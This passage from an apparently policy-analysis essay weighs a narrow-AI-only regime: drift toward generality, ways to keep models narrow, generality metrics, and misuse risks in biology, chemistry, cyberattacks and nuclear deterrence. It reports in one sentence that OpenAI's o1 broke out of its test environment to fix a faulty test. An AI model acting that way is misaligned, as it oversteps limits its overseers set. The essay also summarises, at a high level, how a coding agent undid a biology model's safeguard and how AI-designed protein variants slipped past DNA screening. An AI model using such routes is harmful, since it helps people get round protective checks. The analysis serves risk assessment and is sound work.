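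The danger depends on which general model the developer started from. Under a freeze, an adapted version of a permitted model starts out no more general than the original, so it becomes forbidden only if the extra training makes it much more general. Under a strict rule, the adapted model would be illegal from the start, and companies would have a strong incentive to call it narrow anyway.

### Many services under one coordinator

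A collection of narrow systems might together become general. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that advanced AI would develop in roughly this way. In this model, called Comprehensive AI Services, developers automate one task after another, including the tasks of AI research. One service translates, another designs circuits, and another builds new services on request. Eventually the collection can do anything people want done, at a superhuman level, although no single program in it has broad goals of its own.

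Drexler thinks this is safer than building one general agent because each service has a bounded task, people can inspect what passes between services, and services can check one another's work. He also argues that a general agent would add little value, because customers want particular tasks done. But he warns that such services could help bad actors and make it easier to build dangerous general agents. He says researchers still need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in the system as a whole.

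If Drexler is right, a country could reach superintelligent ability without building any single program that is general on its own, and a narrow-only rule that applied to individual models would permit every step. Keep The Future Human would also permit this if people kept control of the whole system.

So far, developers have built composite systems differently from how Drexler expected. Google's *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor program that hands work to separate agents for proposing, criticising, ranking and improving scientific hypotheses. The division of labour resembles the one he expected, but every agent runs on the same general model, Gemini. Giving one broad model six different instructions is much easier than building six narrow models that can use each other's output.

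This suggests that joining specialists is a weak route to generality under a strict rule, because nobody could legally use a general model as the coordinator. It is a strong route under a freeze, because a frozen general model could coordinate new specialists in biology, engineering and finance every year. The combined system would keep improving without anyone training a forbidden model.

### Tools that users allow to act

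Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools that only give advice are unlikely to stay that way, for economic and technical reasons.

The economic reason is that people are slow. If a human check takes a fraction *h* of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading program whose human supervisor accounts for half the delay can at most double its speed, and a competitor without a supervisor has no such limit. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the person contributed a lot at first, but from about 2007 human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games.

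By the same formula, the argument is weak where human review takes up little of the total time. If a doctor spends an hour approving the design of a drug trial that lasts a month, removing the doctor saves about 0.1% of the time. Drexler similarly sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to machines. Pressure to remove people should therefore be strongest in trading, cyber defence and air combat, and much weaker in medicine and engineering, where liability laws also favour having a person sign off.

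Branwen's technical reason is that a system able to act also learns and reasons better, because it can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to work on a problem. An agent can also simply answer questions, as a tool does, so in principle the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. One could reply that language models gained most of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, without taking any actions.

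Recent results mostly support Branwen. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, were about equally good at predicting text but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall ability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's figures that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from training after the text-prediction stage and from the move to reasoning models. Text prediction has since started to improve quickly again, so both kinds of training matter.

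Training for harder problems may also produce initiative that nobody asked for. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on If Anyone Builds It, a companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. It adds that companies deliberately build agents because customers want them.

A tool can act autonomously and still be narrow. Autonomy is dangerous mainly when the tool is already broad, as a frozen general model or a large composite system would be.

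### Specialists that help to build general AI

A system could also stay narrow and still help someone build general AI. Google's AlphaChip only arranges components on a chip, but the company has used it to lay out several generations of the processors it trains Gemini on. Drexler expected such tools to drive AI progress. He argued that the most direct path to an intelligence explosion is automated research and development, which can use many specialised tools and does not need a general agent.

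The largest measured gains come from systems that contain a general model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini to write variations on a program and an automatic test to select the best. It made one important part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by only 1%. METR's finding about the recent speed-up at Anthropic suggests that the effect has grown since. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

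A regulator probably could not permit strong coding systems and keep them out of AI research, because the skill used to speed up a hospital's database can also speed up a training program. A coding specialist also has to understand what its users want, which takes a good deal of knowledge about business, science and ordinary life.

Even with better research tools, somebody would have to train a general AI, and the compute limits and research ban would still apply. Most of the added danger therefore comes from faster algorithms, covert projects and quick breakouts after the regime collapses, and the estimates for breakdown and secrecy already include much of it. Only the rest counts as drift, as when developers use coding tools to improve a legal product step by step until it is no longer narrow.

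### Technical ways to keep a system narrow

The most promising remedy is to leave unwanted subjects out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material about biological threats from the text they used to train language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Even 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such material did not give the models the missing knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it in the question.

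Filtering has worked less well for DNA. The makers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Black and colleagues (2025) then further trained a version of the model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting viral sequences it had never seen.

A regulator who wants narrow systems also has a harder job than O'Brien and colleagues, who removed one subject and kept the rest. A narrow system must lack almost every subject except its own. If many skills depend on simpler ones in other fields, as in the puzzle with the 64 digits, removing so much could ruin the skill the developer wants to keep.

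Removing abilities after training takes fewer resources but is much less reliable. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their pre-unlearning accuracy on the remaining facts, so unlearning had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

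Developers can also prune a network, which means cutting pieces out of it. Michaud and colleagues tried this on small networks that had learned two separate families of puzzles. After they removed everything they could without losing one family, a little retraining often brought back part of the other, because the two skills shared the same neurons. When they first trained the network with a penalty that pushed unneeded groups of connections towards zero and then pruned it, they could not recover the unwanted skill at all.

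They then pruned a language model with a billion parameters to specialize it in the programming language Python. For a given size and amount of data, this worked better than training a small model from scratch or using distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a large one's answers. But after some retraining, removing random parts worked as well as removing the least useful ones, so the model apparently had no separate "Python" region that they could isolate. They did not test what else the pruned model could still do, which is the result a regulator would most need.

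Distillation takes more computation than pruning but gives better assurance that an unwanted ability is gone, because the small model starts untrained. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made a model suppress an ability and then trained a fresh or partly scrambled copy on its answers. The copy resisted relearning about as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted data, and the process took 60% to 80% of the computation needed for full retraining. A regime could require this for every specialist made from a general model. Somebody would still have to keep the general model to make new specialists, and would be the obvious target for thieves.

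In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose restricting an AI system's agency instead of its breadth. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that forms theories about the world and another that uses them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It would have no goals and take no actions, which could reduce the danger of an AI takeover. Bengio also wants to use it to check the actions of other AI systems. But the paper is a research plan without results from a full system, and a Scientist AI would have broad knowledge, so a user could turn it into a general agent as easily as any other passive model.

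### How a regulator would notice

A regulator needs a measure of generality to tell when a specialist system has become too general. In October 2025, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues proposed one in *A Definition of AGI*. They took ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory and vision, and gave each a weight of 10%. A score of 100% means matching a well-educated adult on all ten. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

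Testing each ability separately is a good way to detect drift, because it measures breadth directly. A chess program should score close to zero on nearly everything, and an inspector can see if a medical model's scores in law and programming rise from one version to the next. The total score is much less useful. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing long-term memories, so a model could be superhuman at most of what matters for seizing power and still score well below 100%. A developer could also train a model to refuse questions outside its field, so inspectors would need to retrain a copy to find out what it can do.

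OpenAI's leaders have suggested a single number instead. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a 22 November article by the company's chief scientist, proposes that companies compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that gives the correct next word a typical probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower figure means better prediction. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

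Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He values perplexity as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes them. First, perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores only 137 on overall ability, against o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, developers could easily make the number look worse. Third, a limit on text prediction alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misalignment.

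Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* quantifies the first objection using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, ability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. It may not hold, because developers under a cap would put far more effort into improvements the cap doesn't restrict.

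In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) illustrate cheating with a very able model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct answers a probability of zero. Auditors would catch this but might miss subtler tricks. Larsen et al. also think it plausible that reinforcement learning on existing models could already produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal as a first step to which companies could add other limits.

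Overall perplexity is also a flawed measure of drift because a single number cannot distinguish a model that is good at many subjects from one that is very good at a few. It might work better if inspectors measured it subject by subject. Ivanov found that models which predict web text well also tend to predict code well, as one would expect of general systems. A true coding specialist should predict code well but do badly on history or medicine. If its predictions in those subjects improved, inspectors would have an early warning of drift, and getting it would take less work than running a full set of ability tests. Cheating would remain a problem, since the developer would have an incentive to make the model look worse at history than it is.

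No such measure can determine how much generality is too much. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI ability on which each point represents the same improvement, as each degree represents the same change in temperature. A legal threshold of 40% or 60% would therefore be arbitrary, but it could still be useful, just as arbitrary speed limits save lives.

Kaplan would also measure a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The last is the most useful for a narrow-only regime, because it would also catch a specialist that stays narrow but helps to build something general. A sensible inspector would combine this measure with ability-by-ability tests, and would test whole products with all their tools connected, because testing the models separately would miss a composite system.

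### A range for leakage by drift

If officials did nothing, there is perhaps a 50% chance that legal development under a human-level ban could take some permitted system well past the limit within 20 years. This would most likely happen by giving frozen general models better tools and new specialist systems. The chance could be lower, because compute limits would restrict all large training runs, including further training of old models, or higher, because general models have kept gaining ability from sources other than text prediction.

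Officials would probably notice a specialist product becoming broader, because companies advertise what their products can do. It is less certain that officials would act, because by then hospitals, banks and armies might depend on the product, each improvement would have been small, and both the United States and China might prefer to loosen the definition of "narrow". A 30% chance that officials fail to stop the broadening in time seems reasonable.

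| Period | Legal systems could pass the limit | Officials fail to stop it | Leakage by drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| 40 years | 70% | 35% | 25% |

For 20 years, multiplying the low estimates of 30% and 15% gives about 5%, and multiplying the high estimates of 70% and 45% gives about 30%. The central estimate is 15%. Like the estimate for secret projects, it applies only while the agreement holds, and it excludes sudden advances in algorithms because the estimate for breakdown already covers them.

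Under a strict rule the chance might be closer to 8%, because nobody could legally adapt a general model or use one to coordinate specialists, though companies would try to pass off broad systems as narrow ones. Under a superintelligence ban it would be perhaps 30% or more, because only gradual improvements would separate legal human-level systems from forbidden ones.

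## What mass harm could people do with narrow systems alone?

Even if a narrow-only regime worked as intended, terrorists and criminals could still have powerful specialist software. How much harm they could do depends on which parts of an attack specialist systems can help with and which require a general assistant. Martin considers biological weapons and cyberattacks the most dangerous near-term weapons that AI could enhance, because much of the work happens in software and many people could obtain the means. Biological weapons pose the greatest catastrophic risk because infections spread by themselves, so a small group could in principle start a pandemic. Chemical weapons harm only the people directly exposed to them, and computer attacks mostly cost money and disrupt services.

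### Design tools and general assistants

Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein structures or DNA sequences, instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to predict what a mutation will do or to design a new protein. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) cites an index of more than 1,100 biological tools released since 2019. Most take a specialist to operate, whereas general assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT explain, plan and troubleshoot for anyone who asks.

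*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black of the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that biosecurity researchers at first treated design tools and general assistants as separate dangers. Design tools increase the worst harm an expert could do, while general assistants increase the number of people who could do harm.

The two effects multiply, because expected harm is roughly the number of capable people times the chance that each attacks times the harm per attack. To use invented numbers, if assistants made five times as many people capable and design tools doubled the harm per attack, expected harm would rise tenfold. Without the assistants, it would only double. A rule that left every design tool in place could therefore still remove most of the added danger.

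This reasoning treats a beginner with an assistant as equal to an expert, which overstates the beginner's ability. If only experts can start a pandemic, removing assistants does little to prevent the worst attacks. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that biological tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need their own policy. If the tools do pose greater risks, a narrow-only regime restricts the less dangerous kind of system.

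### Chemical weapons

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes the best-known misuse of a specialist tool. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, had software that designs possible drugs and normally avoids toxic ones. As an experiment, its researchers ran the software on a 2015 Mac and made it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and many new substances, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

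Nobody made any of the molecules, and the researchers withheld the details. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of drug design, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a tool, but not that the new molecules would be poisonous. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), von Csefalvay called the fear unreasonable, since the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents without AI.

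He is mostly right, because attackers have always had known poisons to choose from. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, plenty of money and a known nerve agent, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people. Making and spreading a chemical weapon were much harder than choosing one. A general assistant could help more with those steps than a design tool could, because it could replace some of the chemists, as Aguirre fears. Chemistry models like ether0, which was adapted from a general model, might do the same.

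Even so, a group with excellent help would struggle to kill more than thousands of people with chemical weapons. These weapons add very little to the risk of an event that kills a large part of humanity, and a narrow-only regime would change that risk very little.

### Biological design tools by themselves

The clearest sign that narrow systems can make the worst possible harm worse is that researchers have used DNA models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the genomes worked, and several produced viruses more infectious than the natural ones they were based on, according to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025). These viruses cannot infect people, but *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) notes that the work raised concern about using similar methods on the genomes of small viruses that could cause a pandemic.

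This result didn't require general AI, but expert scientists chose the target, built the candidates in a laboratory and discarded the many that failed. Designing a virus that spreads well among people is also much harder, because spread depends on immune systems and human behaviour as well as on the genome. The experiment therefore shows that a narrow system can extend what an expert team can make, but not that such a team could make a pandemic virus on demand.

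Data may limit these tools more than computing power does. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train, while the public data it learned from took decades and about $12 billion to collect. If dangerous abilities depend on data that nobody has gathered, better software will not provide those abilities. Righetti and colleagues consider this dependence likely but uncertain, and want governments to restrict access to the most sensitive new datasets.

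A narrow-only regime would do little to slow these tools. Three graduate students built Boltz-1, an open model about as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months, and a project of that size could easily stay below a limit on training compute. The computation used for leading biological models is already growing two- to fourfold a year. If companies could no longer build better general models, some of their money, chips and engineers would move into biology. This would speed up vaccine research but could also speed up the design of dangerous biological agents. Righetti and colleagues report that fewer than 2.5% of releases came with biosecurity tests.

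### What general models add for beginners

The best test of general assistants is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

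The language models made no clear difference. Four of the 77 people with models finished the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without them (6.6%). But with only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a modest effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the work, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

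In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice before the practical work began. This weakens some readers' conclusion that the need for hands-on skill would keep beginners from doing harm whatever a chatbot told them. In one task, only 12 of the 77 people with models succeeded (16%), but only 29 had started the practical stage with a plan that could work, and 12 of 29 is 41%. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

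Language models already help beginners a great deal with biology work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four tests where the two could be compared. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so users were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

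There is little evidence about the newest models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which beginners planned the reconstruction of a virus using either Reflection's own model or an existing one, Kimi K3. The trial was small, covered one pathogen and had no statistically significant result. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that leading models matched or beat PhD biologists at well-documented technical steps, had mixed results on work that required creativity, and could not automate the whole process.

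Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and arrives sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five worrying uses of Claude in biology, and the users were scientists (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Hong and colleagues saw no sign that earlier experience in biology changed the benefit, but nearly all of their participants were beginners, so their trial provides little evidence about graduates.

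General models in late 2026 probably give real help to people with some training and modest help to complete beginners. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) is right to call inexperience in the laboratory a weak safeguard, since people can learn basic skills with practice. But inexperience still stopped most of the beginners in the one large trial to date.

### General models that operate specialist tools

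The division between design tools and assistants no longer holds when a general agent can run the tools itself. A beginner could then use software that once took years of training to use, and an expert could test far more designs. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concludes that the combination may create risks that neither presents to the same degree alone.

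By mid-2026 agents could do this, but not reliably. Lee and colleagues tested seven leading models. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents could also operate two real tools, but they often made errors in handling data. Giving them more biological detail did not consistently help, so even an expert could not easily predict which instructions would work. Models that run only on their makers' servers often refused tasks involving viruses.

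Safeguards inside the specialist tools are weaker. Righetti and colleagues report that one of them, with no background in biology, used a coding agent to undo a biology model's safeguard in a weekend. They judged the resulting risk low, however, because better public models already exist.

This combination makes the difference between a freeze and a strict rule especially large. Under a freeze, a general model from 2026 could still operate the design tools of 2036. Anyone who can run a downloaded model could then use those tools, and some downloadable models refuse very little. BlueDot Impact reports that Chinese language models complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American ones. Under a strict rule, someone who wanted to use a design tool would again have to learn how or recruit an expert, unless they had kept an illegal copy of a general model.

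### Screening orders for DNA

Most designs are harmless until somebody makes them, which usually means ordering DNA from a company. Many of these companies check orders against a list of dangerous sequences. A team led by Microsoft tested this screening in a *Science* paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). They used freely available software to design variants of dangerous proteins, without making the proteins, and ran the genetic sequences through the screening programs. The programs missed many of the variants.

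The team then worked with the suppliers to improve the programs. GlobalSpec, an engineering website, reports that the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. A ban on all general AI would not have changed these events, because specialist software created the weakness and better specialist software mostly repaired it.

The case that controls can contain the danger rests largely on screening DNA orders. An attacker with a perfect design still needs physical material, and a flagged order may attract the police. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, screening is voluntary in the United States, but a bill before Congress, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would make it compulsory and require companies to check who their customers are. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes an extra layer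 of screening by the makers of DNA-writing machines, who check their own customers. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists think current measures are enough.

Experts who have estimated the effect of controls expect them to work well. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives further results from the survey described earlier, which covered epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA companies to screen. By these estimates, the controls would remove 89% of the risk that AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

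There are good reasons to think this is too optimistic. NTI notes that screening for known sequences may miss entirely new designs. The safeguards in the forecast also depend on companies keeping their best models on their own servers, which they can no longer do with models that people have downloaded. And Scher and colleagues suggest that biological weapons may be a technology where attack is cheap and defence is infeasibly difficult. A virus can spread around the world in weeks, while a new vaccine takes months to reach most of it.

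Attackers will probably find gaps in the controls sometimes, but most will not be expert at evading every layer. Controls should therefore stop most amateur attempts and a smaller share of attempts by skilled teams. A narrow-only regime would also stop amateurs more often than skilled teams, so it would block many of the same attempts.

### Computer attacks

General models have changed computer security faster than biology. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave access only to selected organisations so that they could use it to secure their software. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the model could find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind power grids, financial networks and hospitals, and this put AI hacking at the top of the American AI policy agenda.

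Epoch AI's review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. The restriction did not last long. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A freeze that began now would therefore preserve this level of ability.

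Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

The share of flaws that attackers use has stayed stable while the total has grown, so attackers may be using twice as many flaws as before. At 1.4%, they would use about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 in a year with fewer than 50,000. Still, if AI had helped attackers much more than defenders, the share should have risen, and so far it hasn't.

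Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% were therefore listed as fixed, though some repairs may be under way or missing from the list. Large companies can move faster. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). But volunteers maintain much of the software that everyone relies on, and hospitals and power stations often run old equipment that nobody updates.

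### Could a narrow security system do the same?

These results come from general models, so they don't directly show what a narrow system could do. An attack usually involves finding a flaw, turning it into a working way in, and adapting to whatever the victim's network contains. Many attackers also deceive an employee. Some of these steps take much more general ability than others.

Narrow programs have helped find software flaws for decades. In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which seven automatic systems found, exploited and repaired flaws in simplified software without human help. The winner, Mayhem, then came last in a contest against human teams. It did well on bounded problems but struggled against opponents who kept adapting. A modern narrow system would be much better, because security is well suited to reinforcement learning. A computer can check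 automatically whether an attack or repair works.

A specialist security system would probably keep most of a general model's ability to find flaws, perhaps half of its ability to exploit them in unfamiliar systems, and very little of its ability to deceive people. A strict rule would therefore weaken attackers more than defenders, who mainly need to find and repair flaws in software they already know. Defenders would have this advantage only if regulators kept security tools narrow, which is as hard as keeping other coding systems narrow.

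Under a freeze, attackers and defenders would both keep the AI tools they already have. Scher and colleagues expect AI to be able to attack important systems before defenders have hardened them all. If models stopped improving, defenders could work through the backlog without a stronger model adding to it every few months. But they would also miss out on better tools for automatic repair, which they currently lack. A freeze still seems more likely to help them, because the delay now comes mainly from testing and installing repairs, which a more capable model would speed up only a little.

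Computer attacks would also have to be extremely destructive to count as a catastrophe. The 2017 NotPetya attack did about $10 billion of damage worldwide but did not cause mass deaths. To kill a large part of humanity, attackers would have to keep electricity, water and food supplies shut down in many countries for months, while engineers everywhere tried to restore them. Criminals would have little reason to try this, and it would be extremely difficult even with a model like Mythos.

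### How much the regime lowers the risk

The forecasts give a rough measure of how much general models add to biological risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the result of Hong and colleagues' trial. The median prediction was that 27% of people with language models would succeed, about five times the true figure. After learning the result, the group's median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

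| Laboratory ability of novices with language models | Yearly chance of a large outbreak | Chance over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| As in the 2025 trial | 0.2% | 4% |
| Five times as many succeed as with the internet alone | 0.7% | 13% |
| Half of all novices succeed | 1.3% | 23% |

The last column assumes a constant yearly chance. A large outbreak here means one that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. That is far below a catastrophe, so only the ratios between the rows are useful.

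Suppose general models would reach the bottom row without restraints, and a freeze would hold them only to the middle row because people would keep finding better ways to use today's models and connect them to new design tools. The freeze would then cut the risk by 46%, from 1.3% to 0.7%. A strict rule might cut it by 69%, from 1.3% to 0.4%, allowing for surviving copies and better specialist tools.

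Good screening and safeguards would reduce the risk more than the freeze would. If they removed 89% of the risk that general models add, as the experts forecast, the yearly chance without a freeze would be about 0.32%. Adding the freeze would lower that by only about a fifth, to about 0.25%. A government worried mainly about engineered pandemics should therefore begin with compulsory screening, which takes much less diplomacy and doesn't restrict useful AI. The freeze would help more if the controls turned out to be weak.

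The effect on computer attacks is smaller and less certain. A freeze might lower the risk of the worst attacks by a quarter, and a strict rule might lower it by half. But a freeze could also slightly raise the risk for a few years if better models would have let defenders clear their backlog sooner.

With most of the weight on biology, a human-level ban would lower the risk of deliberate mass harm by about 35% (range 15% to 55%). A strict rule would lower it by about 60%. A superintelligence ban would lower it by perhaps 10%, because human-level assistants would keep improving. These figures are lower than the 40% to 80% assumed earlier for misuse as a whole, which also includes people using obedient general AI to take power.

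Deliberate mass harm by individuals and groups might account for 15 of every 100 points of catastrophic risk from AI. That is slightly more than misuse received in the 2020 survey of existential risks, because smaller disasters are easier to cause. If so, a human-level ban would remove about 5 of these points, which are already counted in the covered share, and leave about 10 (range 7 to 13) as residual narrow risk. A strict rule would leave about 6.

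## Could narrow military systems upset nuclear deterrence or start a war?

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back. If the United States attacked Russia's nuclear forces, Russia's surviving missiles could still destroy American cities, so the United States has no good reason to attack. Russia is in the same position. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) defines "strategic stability" as a situation in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first.

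Narrow systems could make nuclear deterrence less stable without breaking any rule of a narrow-only regime. Better sensors could find the submarines and mobile missiles that would otherwise survive an attack. Better missile defence could stop the few weapons that survived, and faster warning and decision aids could leave leaders less time to think. Unlike an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war would require no new weapon, because the warheads already exist.

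In a 2018 report on AI and the risk of nuclear war, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, an American research organisation, concluded that AI could undermine stability by 2040 even if it controlled no weapons. One reason they gave is that governments act on what they believe a rival's AI can do.

### Finding hidden missiles

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that nuclear arsenals were becoming easier to destroy. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their Belfer Center summary of the research, explains that governments protect nuclear weapons by putting them in reinforced silos, moving and hiding them, and owning many of them. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a reinforced silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017.

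If an attacker aimed two such warheads at each of 200 silos, about 166 silos would survive at 1985 accuracy and about two at 2017 accuracy. Even then, the chance of destroying all 200 would be only 13% (0.99^200), assuming the attacker made no other mistakes. Most of the improvement came from better navigation and missile guidance, which a narrow-only regime would still allow.

AI matters more for weapons that move. An hour after a satellite last photographed it, a launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. After ten minutes, that area is only about 140 square kilometres. Large groups of small satellites can take pictures this frequently, and machine learning can search them far faster than human analysts can. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) conclude that a combination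 of new technologies could allow constant tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers. They add that the same technologies could help arsenals survive through better deception, communication and warning.

Past attempts to find mobile missiles and submarines have had mixed results. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. But Lieber and Press point out that long before modern AI, during parts of the Cold War, the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

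Some government advisers take the threat seriously. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* describes a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear warheads. The report called for the United States to build mobile land-based missiles in case better sensors exposed its submarines. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing report a similar worry in China and Russia about those countries' mobile launchers. These fears concern future systems, and Livermore stands to benefit from new weapons.

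Sceptics stress physical limits. Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves, so navies mainly find submarines by listening for them, and modern submarines are very quiet. An algorithm cannot detect a submarine from sound that never reaches a microphone. An attacker would also have to destroy submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same moment. That operation would have thousands of steps, and nobody could rehearse it.

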